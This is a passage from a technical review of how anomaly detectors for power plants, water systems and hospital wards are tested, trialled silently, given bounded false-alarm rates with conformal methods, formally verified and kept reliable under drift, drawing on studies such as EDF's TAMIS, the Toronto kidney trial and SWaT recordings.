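Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026) have a milder form of the same problem in *From Benchmarks to Production*. Their system, TAMIS, looks for errors in the next-day production forecasts of EDF, the main French electricity company. To test it on one labelled day, they used all the other labelled days, including later ones, to train the part that combines its scores. TAMIS could therefore have learned from a kind of error that first occurred after the test day.

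In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) tested 29 methods on data kept in chronological order. The hourly data, from 1996 to 2021, came from EDF's Blayais nuclear site, where leaves and other river debris can clog the cooling-water filters and trigger an automatic reactor shutdown. They trained the methods on the first quarter of the record and gave credit for warnings up to three days before an event, but none for warnings after it. Most methods detected two obvious clusters of shutdowns, but few detected three that were more isolated.

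A replay also needs a separate stretch of data for choosing the threshold. If the developer adjusts the detector after seeing the final test data, those data have become training data, and the owner needs new data for the test.

### Who decides what was a real event?

At EDF, experts labelled 6,931 days of forecasts by hand and found 376 anomalies. Now that TAMIS is in use, experts confirm or reject its alerts in a daily report, and Vautier and colleagues use these answers as new labels. This is an efficient way to measure precision, but the report contains only the highest-ranked cases, so experts never see the anomalies TAMIS misses and the new labels omit them.

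Experts can check a random sample of days without an alert to estimate how often the detector misses an anomaly. If they check 300 such days and find no anomaly, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of alert-free days contain one. That still allows three or four missed anomalies a year in a single series of forecasts.

People should label events before they see the alarms, since an alarm could influence their judgement. They should also be able to answer "cannot tell", as the reviewers of the ward patch alerts did in 20 cases. Existing records can also mislead: Bakker and colleagues relied on reported bursts, so an alarm for a real leak that nobody reported would have counted as false.

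Even correct labels may not explain a false alarm. Many of the methods that Parrino and colleagues tested flagged 20 July 2012 and 4 July 2013, when one reactor had a scheduled shutdown. The plant was behaving unusually, but an operator who had planned the shutdown would have gained nothing from the alarms. With a maintenance calendar, the detector or its users could have dismissed them.

### How many events, and how many quiet weeks?

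The test should count whole events and separate episodes of false alarms, since scoring every reading distorts the result. If a detector misses a share $m$ of events, its chance of catching all of $n$ independent events is

$$(1-m)^n$$

If a detector misses 10% of anomalies ($m$ = 10%), its chance of catching all 29 in a test ($n$ = 29) is 4.7%. A detector with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to pass, so catching all 29 supports a miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence.

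For false alarms that arrive independently at a rate of $r$ a week, the chance of seeing none in $T$ weeks is

$$e^{-rT}$$

If a detector makes one error a week on average, the chance of three weeks without an error is just under 5%. Three weeks without an error therefore support a rate below one a week. If the detector makes a few errors during the test, the test has to be longer to support the same claim.

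| Errors of that kind | Events needed for a miss rate below 10% | Weeks needed for under one false alarm a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 3 |
| 1 | 46 | 5 |
| 2 | 61 | 7 |

Many good detectors fail the shortest tests. A detector that misses only 5% of events has a 23% chance of catching all 29 events in a test, and one that averages a false alarm every two weeks has a 22% chance of getting through three weeks without one. An owner who can run a longer test should plan one that allows a few errors. Repeating the short test until the detector passes is not a substitute, because a detector with exactly one false alarm a week has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten three-week tests.

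These calculations assume that events are independent, but real events often come in groups. The Blayais record contains 20 shutdown events, but they fall into six periods, two of which are in the training data. If a method caught all four remaining periods, the result would support only a miss rate below 53%. The Dutch test had more events. If the burst detector caught 30 of the 38 larger bursts, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 63% to 90%.

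What happens during the quiet weeks also matters more than how many there are. An owner can't learn from three weeks in June how a detector will respond to frozen pipes in January. The Dutch data covered every season five times, and Bakker and colleagues found false alarms on 3% of days, or about 11 days a year.

### Adding faults and attacks

A plant that has one attack a year would take 29 years to collect 29 attacks, so industry has to make its own test events. The simplest method is to write false readings into a recording. Blakely took his nine attacks from a hazard analysis of the sodium facility, which identified ways its control could fail. This is better than letting the detector's developer invent them, because developers tend to think of attacks their detector can catch. He also compared each altered stretch with the same stretch unaltered, so the attack was the only difference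 between them.

A recording can't react to a false reading, however. Suppose a tester replaces the true water level with a constant 700 mm. In the recording, the controller still opens the inlet valve when the true level falls to the low mark, because it was working from the true reading. The altered data then show an open valve beside an apparently full tank. A real attack would not produce that combination, since a controller given the false reading would keep the valve shut, so this test is too easy. Other tests may be too hard, because in a real attack the rest of the plant would have reacted and given the detector more signs of the attack to detect. Blakely considers it undetermined which effect is larger.

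A simulator can solve this problem if the tester adds the attack while the simulation is running, so that the simulated controllers respond to it. Blakely could have run his simulator this way but did not. A more realistic version connects real controllers to the simulator. The controllers run their own programs, with their real delays and faults, and only the water or steam is simulated. Such a test can show whether an alarm sounds before a controller empties the tank, but it cannot give a trustworthy false-alarm rate, because simulated readings lack much of a plant's noise.

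Testers can stage a few events on the real equipment. A water company can imitate a burst pipe by opening a fire hydrant. Testers usually use a simulator for the most dangerous events, such as a reactor overheating.

Water companies that want to test a detector on their own data have a public example to follow. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2015) describes how the agency let developers train and test contamination detectors on raw data from water companies, with simulated contamination events added. The agency measured both detections and invalid alerts, and also recalculated results for the five products listed in the executive summary at other alarm thresholds.

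If all 29 injected events are the same sensor drifting at slightly different speeds, they are not independent. Testers should vary the equipment, the time of day, the size of the change and what the attacker knows. Even then, the miss rate applies only to attacks like the ones they injected, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks.

Hospitals can inject technical faults too, such as a loose sensor or a frozen reading. They have less need to simulate illness, since about 29 of 580 patients will deteriorate at the 5% rate in the earlier example.

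### A silent trial of a kidney model

In a silent trial, the detector runs on live data and records its alarms without showing them to the staff who would act on them. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran such a trial for a model that reads ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have a blockage that will need surgery. The published figures show unusually clearly what a silent trial can find, although the model is not a bedside alarm.

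In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) set the threshold to catch 90% of blocked kidneys, a target clinical experts chose because a miss would be especially harmful. From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the predictions. The researchers later checked which patients the doctors had decided to operate on. The table gives the results for the image-only version of the model.

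| Test | Kidney observations | Ranked correctly | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the original data | About 330 | 90% | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Same trial, images prepared differently | 523 | 84% | 99% | 74% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 711 | 92% | 99% | 48% |

In the first trial, the model classified every kidney as blocked, so its sensitivity was perfect but it also raised a false alarm for every kidney that wasn't blocked. The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger, but adding age to the model hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs restored most of the model's performance.

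Replaying the old data could not have exposed this, because all the old images had the right format. The two datasets came from the same hospital, so buying a locally developed model would not have been enough either.

Kwong and colleagues had used the first trial to find and test their correction, so they needed the second trial to check it. The 711 observations in that trial came from only 202 patients, 28 of whom had a blockage. Even if the model had missed none of the 28, supporting a miss rate below 10% would have taken 29 independent cases. Precision was also low. With 75 blocked kidneys among the 711 observations, only about one in five flagged kidneys was blocked.

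Silent trials can also show that the event has become rarer. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a model that ran silently on chest X-rays in May and June 2020. Of 375 examinations, 10.1% preceded a deterioration within 96 hours, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. That change alone would reduce the precision of a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate from 67% to 47%.

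### What the reviews of silent trials found

Most hospitals that run silent trials measure little besides the model's technical performance. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) covers 75 of the 891 articles found in a search of the literature from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as sensitivity and precision. Far fewer checked the model's output against what had happened to the patients on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The reviewers found relatively little about how people would use the systems.

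They also found no formal guidelines for such trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, concludes that the methods vary and that nobody has standardised them. An international project called CANAIRI is drafting guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

A model that predicts length of stay is much easier to check than a sepsis alarm, because hospitals record the discharge date but have no similarly convenient label for sepsis. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently tested a length-of-stay model on 1,052 admissions of children with heart conditions over six months in 2024. Nobody had to read the charts, because the discharge date showed whether each prediction was right.

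### Silence in a plant

A plant's owner can run a silent trial in the same way to learn how many false alarms to expect, whether data arrive on time and which sensors have stopped reporting. But if no attack occurs, the trial can't show whether the detector would miss one. To test that, the owner can add false readings to a copy of the live data. This doesn't affect the plant, but the controllers won't respond to the false readings.

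An industrial study with counts like Toronto's is hard to find. The Dutch burst test has counts of events, detections and false alarms, but it was a replay. In Cincinnati, a contamination detector called CANARY analysed 69 data streams from 15 monitoring stations, according to EPA's *Evaluation of the Water Quality Monitoring Component* (2015). Its alerts appeared in a control room staffed day and night, and operators investigated them, so this was a live pilot. EDF has not put any of the 29 methods tested on the Blayais data into use.

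Plants may run trials without publishing the results. Owners have reasons to keep them secret, judging by the refusals Asiri and colleagues met. But an owner who wants to know how a detector performed elsewhere will usually have to ask the vendor for a customer to call.

### When treatment makes a good alarm look false

Staff keep doing their jobs during a silent trial, which can hide the detector's successes. Suppose the detector raises an alarm for a patient at two o'clock, and at three a doctor notices the patient's fast breathing and starts treatment. The patient recovers without a transfer to intensive care. If the trial counts only such transfers as real events, it will count this alarm as false, although the patient was ill and the alarm came an hour before the doctor noticed.

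A detector's measured precision can depend heavily on whether alarms for patients who were treated in time count as correct. Of 100 alarms, for example, 30 might precede a transfer to intensive care, 20 might concern ill patients whom doctors treat in time, and 50 might concern patients who were never in danger. Precision is then 30% if only transfers count and 50% if treated patients count too.

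Something similar may have happened at Blayais. Many of the methods gave higher scores around 20 March 2007, when a high river flow and then a strong spring tide had created ideal conditions for clogging. No reactor shut down. Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have intervened beforehand. If so, the warning was correct but looks like an error in the record. They have no proof of this, and the same explanation could easily excuse any false alarm.

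Counting treatment as the event makes the results depend on clinicians' judgement, as in the kidney trial, which used surgery as the label. For sepsis, it would also reward a model for following doctors' suspicions, as Epic's apparently did. It would be better to have clinicians review the charts of patients who had an alarm but no transfer, along with some who had neither, without telling them which patients had alarms. They can then report treated patients as a separate group.

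If a researcher watching the hidden alarms in a silent trial believes that a patient is dying or a tank is about to overflow, someone must warn the staff. The team should agree beforehand who may do this, and it should mark those cases because the trial has influenced them.

### Letting a few people answer

The plant owner or hospital needs a limited pilot to see what people do with an alarm, because a silent trial can't show this. The pilot should run on one ward or one part of a plant, with all the existing alarms still in place, and involve the staff who would answer the alarms later, including the night shift. It can measure how long staff spend on each alarm, how often they find the cause, and whether they miss something else in the meantime. Such a pilot goes further than the demonstration that Fung and colleagues recommend for building trust.

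Plant pilots may also produce too few real alarms. At three false alarms a week, operators would answer 24 in eight weeks and might never see a real one. The owner can stage some events on the pilot's screen, as in a fire drill. Staff should know that drills will happen but not when, and a supervisor who knows the schedule has to be ready to stop anyone from shutting down the real plant.

Hospitals have a guideline for reporting this stage, DECIDE-AI, which applies to early clinical trials of AI systems that support decisions. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The guideline covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones.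 Researchers have to state, for example, who the intended users are and how the system will fit into patients' care.

DECIDE-AI tells researchers what to report but sets no pass mark, so a pilot could follow every item and show that a detector is useless, which would still be a good use of the pilot. A pilot on one ward is too small to show whether patients live longer. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a way to study a model's behaviour safely before the expensive randomised trials that can measure its effect on patients.

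### Can the vendor's test replace a local one?

Vendors can do some of this testing better than their customers can. A vendor with many customers can collect more real events than any one site will see and can afford a simulator with real controllers. It would be wasteful for every small water company to repeat that work.

A vendor can't measure a site's false-alarm rate without the site's data, and sites differ even within one company. Vautier and colleagues trained TAMIS on one set of EDF's forecasts and then applied it to a separate set from thermal power stations, where its average precision across thresholds fell by about 34%. The second set contained only 12 anomalies, so the size of the drop is uncertain. EDF starts a new site with the general model and retrains it as local experts confirm or reject its alerts.

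*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes a major gap in evidence about medical AI's local performance, fairness and safety. Water companies can gather local evidence on their detectors more easily with the EPA's free *Event Detection System Deployment, Integration, and Evaluation System (EDDIES)*, which adds simulated contamination to a company's own data and scores the detector's output. The company can withhold the final test data from the vendor so that no one can tune the detector to them.

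It makes sense for the vendor to provide most of the evidence on missed events and for the site to measure false alarms itself. The site should also inject a few events to check that the detector works with its equipment. Ten would probably reveal a failure as complete as the one in Toronto, provided the test also includes normal data. But catching all ten supports only a miss rate below 26%, so the evidence for a vendor's claim to miss just 5% would still come almost entirely from the vendor's own test.

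## Which properties of a detector can be guaranteed mathematically?

A test on 10 or 29 staged events supports claims only about similar events, and even those claims are statistically uncertain. Mathematics can support two stronger kinds of claim. Conformal methods use scores from past normal data to set a threshold with a bounded false-alarm rate. Formal verification proves a statement about a neural network's output for every input in a given range, including unrecorded inputs. A detector with both guarantees could still miss the next attack.

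### A threshold with a bounded false-alarm rate

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the basic conformal method. The developer trains the detector on one part of the normal data, then runs it on a separate part, the calibration data, to get $n$ normal scores. Each new score $s$ then gets a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as } s}{n+1}$$

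The detector raises an alarm if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate the owner will accept. If a new score is higher than all but one of 19 calibration scores, $p$ is 2/20, or 0.10.

To prove this, suppose the new reading is normal and nothing distinguishes it in advance from the calibration readings. Leaving ties aside, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The p-value is at most $k/(n+1)$ only when the new score is among the $k$ highest, which has probability $k/(n+1)$. The probability that $p\le\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$. Ties only make $p$ larger, so they can't cause extra false alarms.

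The argument doesn't depend on how the detector calculates its scores, so a plant owner can apply it to a vendor's black box using only the scores the detector gives to normal data from the plant.

Low false-alarm rates require a lot of calibration data. With $n$ normal scores to calibrate on, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For a detector that decides every minute, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% means about one false alarm a week. That rate requires at least 9,999 normal scores, which take just under a week to collect at one a minute. With 9,998, the detector would never raise an alarm.

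Fung and colleagues set their SWaT threshold in a very similar way. The conformal version adds a small correction and makes explicit the assumption that the false-alarm rate depends on.

The bound also holds only on average over all possible calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that an owner has just one such set, and the false-alarm rate it gives may exceed the bound. With 9,999 independent scores, the threshold is the highest of them. The true false-alarm rate is then above 0.01% in about 37% of cases, and more than twice that in about 14%. To be 90% sure of a rate below 0.01%, the owner needs 23,025 scores, or 16 days of data. The paper gives a way to calculate p-values with this stronger guarantee, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure to search for a suitable threshold.

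### What correlated and drifting data do to the bound

The proof assumes exchangeability. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines this to mean that reordering the observations would not change their joint probability. Plant data violate this assumption. For example, the water level at 10:01 is close to the level at 10:00, but a shuffled record would show the level jumping up and down.

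Correlation between successive readings makes the calibration set less informative than it looks. If disturbances last about 20 minutes, a week of one-minute readings contains only about 500 separate stretches of that length, not 10,080 independent observations. If no rare disturbance occurs that week, the data are of little use for estimating how high scores go during one.

Drift can do more damage. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve, and a worn pump raises their average by one standard deviation. A threshold that used to give one false alarm a week would then give about 33 a week.

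Hospitals can get closer to exchangeability by using one score per patient, because one patient's illness usually reveals little about the next patient's. For a 1% false-alarm rate, they would need scores from 99 patients who stayed well. The assumption still fails if the ward starts admitting sicker patients. The bound also holds only on average across patients, so it does not rule out cases like the San Francisco patient whose weak heart signal produced 45% of the checked alarms.

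An owner can check for such failures by calculating p-values for new data known to be normal. About 5% of the p-values should be below 0.05, 10% below 0.10, and so on. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports a failed check of this kind in simulated particle-collider data, where too many ordinary events had low p-values. The physicists corrected the problem by giving more weight to calibration scores that were more common in the new data than in the old. A plant could do the same after a change of season, but if the new data already include an attack, the correction may make the attack's scores look more normal.

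Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as alarms come in and drop the assumption of exchangeability. A simple version keeps a working limit $\alpha_t$ and updates it after every decision:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the detector has just given a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. A false alarm lowers the working limit, which then rises slowly until the next one. Adding up the updates over $T$ decisions gives the share of decisions that were false alarms:

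$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The working limit can't fall below $-\gamma$, because the detector raises no alarms once the limit reaches zero. Therefore the last term can't exceed $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$, which shrinks as $T$ grows. In the long run, the false-alarm rate can't stay above $\alpha$, no matter how the data drift.

This guarantee covers the long-run average but not any particular day, and the detector can meet it by going silent. With a target of 0.01% and $\gamma$ at 0.005, one false alarm pushes the limit below zero, and it takes 9,999 minutes to recover, so no attack could set off the alarm for almost a week. With $\gamma$ at 0.00001 the detector stays active, but the bound then allows up to 11 false alarms beyond the target. Operators also have to report which alarms were false. If the software assumes that all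 of them were, the first alarms in a real attack will make the detector less sensitive to the rest of it.

### The bound says nothing about missed events

A conformal threshold limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch real events. A detector that gave every reading a random score would satisfy the bound, yet it would alarm on only 0.01% of attack readings, the same rate as for normal readings. Hennhöfer and colleagues also note that the quality of the scores affects how many anomalies the detector finds, but not whether the bound holds.

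The same proof can bound the probability of missing an event if the calibration data consist of real events instead of normal readings. A hospital with records of 199 deteriorations could set its threshold at the 20th-lowest of their scores. The next comparable deterioration would then score below the threshold, and be missed, with a probability of at most 20/200, or 10%. The hospital would have to accept the false-alarm rate that came with that threshold. A plant that is attacked once a year would not have enough recorded attacks to set a threshold this way.

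Hennhöfer and colleagues also describe how to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts a batch of $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate. It then flags the $k$ readings with the smallest p-values. On the public Shuttle dataset, with the limit set at 20%, 18% of the flagged readings were false alarms and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

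The limit means much less when most batches contain no real events. Suppose a plant applies the procedure once a week with a 20% limit. Every alarm in a week without an attack is false, so the procedure limits the chance of any alarm that week to 20%. If an attack occurs in only one week of the year, about ten of the other 51 weeks could have false alarms. Most weeks with alarms would then contain only false ones, even though the procedure stayed within its limit.

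### Proving a statement about every input

Formal verification covers all inputs in a region instead of a sample. The engineer writes a condition on the inputs and another on the output, and a solver tries to prove that every input meeting the first produces an output meeting the second.

For example, a single unit of a neural network might calculate $\max(0,\,2a-b)$ from two sensor readings, where $a$ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and $b$ from 0.1 to 0.3. The lowest possible output is 0.5, when $a=0.4$ and $b=0.3$, and the highest is 1.1, when $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$. None of the infinitely many inputs in this range can therefore reach an alarm threshold of 1.2. If the threshold were 1.0, the input $a=0.6$, $b=0.1$ would exceed it, and an engineer could examine that counterexample.

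The calculation gets harder when units feed into one another. Suppose the network has a second unit, $\max(0,\,a-b)$, whose output lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and subtracts it from the first. Combining the two ranges gives a final output between 0.0 and 1.0. But $(2a-b)-(a-b)$ is $a$, so the true range is 0.4 to 0.6. The simple calculation overestimates the range because it allows for $a$ being 0.6 in one unit while it is 0.4 in the other. It therefore can't prove that the output stays below 0.8, even though the output never exceeds 0.6.

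Solvers avoid this error by carrying the formulas forward instead of only the ranges. The result is exact if each unit's input is always positive or always negative. But if the input $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the unit $\max(0,x)$ bends at 0, and a fast solver replaces it with straight-line bounds, such as an upper bound of $(x+1)/2$. At $x=0$ this bound allows an output of up to 0.5, when the real output is 0, and the slack accumulates from layer to layer.

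*VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2023) shows how quickly proofs can become harder to obtain as networks grow. It used a bound-based solver to check whether a small change to every pixel could alter how a network read a handwritten digit. The solver ruled this out for 85% of images in a network with two layers of 100 units, 67% with eight layers of 100, and 22.5% with eight layers of 200. A proof can fail just because the bounds are too loose, so the larger networks were not necessarily more fragile.

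A solver can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases. For $x$ between −1 and 0 the unit's output is exactly 0, and for $x$ between 0 and 1 it is exactly $x$, so the unit's bounds are exact in each case. But each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, and 150 of them produce about $10^{45}$. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN splits the input region only where its bounds are inconclusive, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Even so, a verifier with a time limit may return "unknown" instead of "true" or "false" (*Toward AI Trustworthiness*, 2026).

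Proofs also depend on the software that produces them. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier programs for certifying networks could be exploited to give wrong certificates in some circumstances. They wrote a certifier and formally verified its code.

### Proofs for power grids

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) applies these methods to power systems. Its networks classify a grid's operating state as safe or unsafe, depending for example on whether the grid could survive losing any one of a list of power lines. They do not detect anomalies in sensor data, but the proofs would work the same way for a detector that classifies readings as normal or abnormal.

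They wrote each unit as a set of linear constraints with an on-off variable $r$. If $\hat z$ is the unit's input and $z$ its output, then:

$$z\ge \hat z,\qquad z\ge 0,\qquad z\le \hat z-\hat z^{\min}(1-r),\qquad z\le \hat z^{\max}r$$

Setting $r$ to 1 forces $z$ to equal $\hat z$, and setting it to 0 forces $z$ to be 0. Standard optimisation software can then search all the combinations exactly.

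For a grid with nine buses, or junctions, one study used a neural network with three layers of 50 units, which was 98.3% accurate. Calculating how far generation and load could rise from their minimum before the network classified any state as unsafe took 473 seconds on a laptop. Removing 80% of the network's connections and retraining it lowered accuracy by half a percentage point and cut the calculation time to 2.1 seconds. For a grid with 162 buses and a network with four layers of 100 units, the solver had no answer after 50 minutes with the full network, but took 22 seconds with the thinned one.

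The results also show that a proof about a network can be correct even when the network is wrong. The thinned nine-bus network provably classified every state as safe up to 32.7% of the normalised range, but unsafe states actually began at 31.7%. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis could detect the error because they could calculate the true answer from the physics of the grid. Adding 1,152 misclassified states like these to the nine-bus training data raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%.

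Newer work covers networks designed for the layout of a grid. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) verified three-layer networks that predict the voltage at each bus. Each prediction depends only on buses up to three lines away, typically 15 to 35 of the 118 in the largest grid, so the solver can ignore the rest. The table shows how many of the predicted voltages they proved would stay within the permitted range when the power readings varied slightly.

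| Grid | Proved, readings vary by 0.1% | Proved, readings vary by 1% | Seconds per case at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 buses | 99.2% | 82.7% | 5.1 |
| 39 buses | 89.7% | 71.7% | 18.5 |
| 118 buses | 91.5% | 76.8% | 16.9 |

For the 39-bus grid, the share was still only 89.8% when the variation was 0.001%, so most of the remaining 10.2% were probably predictions that were outside the permitted range even without any variation. The share fell further at 1%, where looser bounds left more results inconclusive.

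Tumlin and colleagues also tested a network that predicts whether a fault will cause a cascade of failures. For 99 of 100 grid states, they proved that small changes in the readings could not alter its prediction, taking 0.36 seconds per state. But the network was right in only about 81% of test cases, and a prediction can be proven stable even if it is wrong.

Large grids remain difficult to verify. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that exact methods like the one Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used scale poorly, and recommends fast, loose bounds during training and slower, tighter ones afterwards. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses testing instead of formal proof for its medium-sized grids because proof would take too much computation.

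### Proofs for patient monitoring

Medical examples are rarer and use small networks. Baninajjar and colleagues worked with 23 networks that detect epileptic seizures from brain signals, one for each patient, and 14 that detect abnormal heartbeats. The seizure networks take 2,048 inputs and have two small filtering layers and a layer of 40 units. The heartbeat networks take 320 inputs and have one filtering layer and a layer of 40 units.

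Removing as many connections as possible without changing the networks' answers on a set of validation data made it possible to prove stability for up to 24 times as many seizure samples and 34 times as many heartbeat samples. Such ratios can be large because almost no samples could be proven stable before. On handwritten digits, the biggest improvement was a factor of 76, from 0.5% of images to 38%. Removing connections also lowered average accuracy on seizures from 85.7% to 82.5%. A hospital might reasonably prefer the original network, since missing a seizure is worse than being unable to prove stability.

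A proof is easier to interpret when medicine supplies a definite limit. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network dosing the antibiotic vancomycin never takes the drug above the upper limit of its therapeutic range, however long treatment lasts. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt et al., 2026) describes a vancomycin network that takes five inputs, such as the current drug concentration and the patient's weight, and was trained on simulated data. These networks control a treatment and do not raise alarms. The *Vancomycert* proof also relies on a mathematical model of how the drug behaves in the body, which may not hold for a patient with failing kidneys.

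### Can an attacker nudge a detector across its threshold?

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) offers a certificate for anomaly detectors, which guarantees that no change to the readings smaller than a given size can alter the detector's decision. The guarantee covers attempts to hide an anomaly and attempts to cause a false alarm.

Their method adds random noise to many copies of the input, scores each copy and uses a percentile of the scores, such as the median, as the new anomaly score. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and an attacker's change has a total size of at most $r$, the new median can't exceed the old score at percentile

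$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.5, this is the 84th percentile. If 84% of the noisy copies score below the threshold, no change of that size can trigger a false alarm. The software estimates the percentile from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen probability, 99.9% in the experiments, and not with certainty.

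The certificate covers only small changes because the total size $r$ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The SWaT detectors that Fung and colleagues tested use 50 readings of each of 51 signals, or 2,550 numbers. A total of 0.5 allows each number to change by only about 0.01 standard deviations if all of them change equally. The false water level in the first section's example moved a single reading by more than one standard deviation, which is beyond the certified limit. More noise would let the certificate cover larger changes but would also blur the anomalies the detector is supposed to find.

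Liu and colleagues extended the certificate to a distance measure that allows readings to shift or stretch in time, since an attacker might delay a signal instead of altering its values. Against such attacks, their detectors' F1 scores were up to 18.7% higher than those of detectors with the ordinary certificate. But the certified distance can be zero if the signal changes quickly from one reading to the next.

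### Nobody can fully define "anomalous"

The central objection to formal verification is that a proof needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody can write down every condition that should set off an alarm. If someone could, the plant could use that list as its detector instead of a neural network. *AutoSpec* (2024) describes reliance on human-written specifications as a limit of current methods and generates specifications automatically. This can save work, but a specification derived from recordings of normal operation would probably have the same gaps as a detector trained on those recordings.

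Even a well-written requirement can be impossible to meet. For example, no network can raise an alarm on replayed readings like those in Blakely's tests and stay silent when the same readings are genuine, unless it also receives other data.

Defenders of verification can reply that partial properties are still worth proving, such as that ordinary sensor noise alone never triggers an alarm at a plant. Many solvers handle only linear conditions, and the anomaly score in the first section isn't linear because it averages squared errors. An engineer could instead prove that, with such noise, the size of every prediction error stays below 0.316. Each squared error, and therefore their average, would then be below that example's alarm threshold of 0.10.

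On a ward, it might be useful to guarantee that a faster breathing rate never lowers the risk score of a patient who is already breathing too fast. A network could learn the opposite if the sickest patients in its training data were treated fastest and did well. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) presents a way to prove whether a network has such a property, and to retrain it until it does.

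If an engineer can state exactly when an alarm must sound, for instance when a pump has run for 20 minutes without the liquid level falling, running that rule beside the detector is simpler than proving that the network obeys it. A proof is more valuable for properties that a separate rule can't enforce, such as stability under noise or a risk score that never falls when a reading gets worse.

The proof must also cover the steps that prepare the network's input. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied a system that detects faults in the spinning wheels used to steer satellites. Its two neural networks have only ten hidden units each, so the solver could always reach a definite answer about them. But the software first turns raw measurements into histograms, a step not designed for verification, so they could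 not verify the whole algorithm. The failure in the Toronto kidney trial came from the image format, so a proof about the network's response to small changes would probably not have revealed it.

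## How is a detector kept reliable once it is live?

A detector can pass every test and still start failing a year later, even though nobody has changed it. Its description of normal stays fixed while pumps wear out, technicians replace sensors and hospitals admit different patients. Engineers call these changes drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. In a plant, a new pump can cause abrupt drift, a slowly blocking filter gradual drift, a set point that managers raise in small steps incremental drift, and the return of winter recurring drift.

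### Three to four alarms an hour

Recordings of the SWaT water plant exist for 2015, 2017 and 2019, so researchers can test how a detector's performance changes over time. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on the 2015 data and set a conformal threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the 2017 data the rate was about 1%, or three to four alarms an hour, and the same few sensors repeatedly caused them. The team did not examine those signals in detail, but possible causes include worn equipment, ageing or recalibrated sensors, and changes in the surroundings.

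The two repairs tested were recalibration, which keeps the network but sets a new threshold from its scores on 2017 data, and retraining, which fits a new network to that data. Both held the false-alarm rate at its target on the 2019 recordings, but neither detected attacks well. A version that read network messages instead of sensor values caught two of six attacks. Six attacks are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but an owner who checked only false alarms would have thought the repairs had worked.

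Koistinen and colleagues suspect that the plant's configuration or use had changed, so the old relationships between signals no longer held. A new threshold can't correct for such a change. They still consider retraining the most reliable option for the network version, although it did not restore detection in this case.

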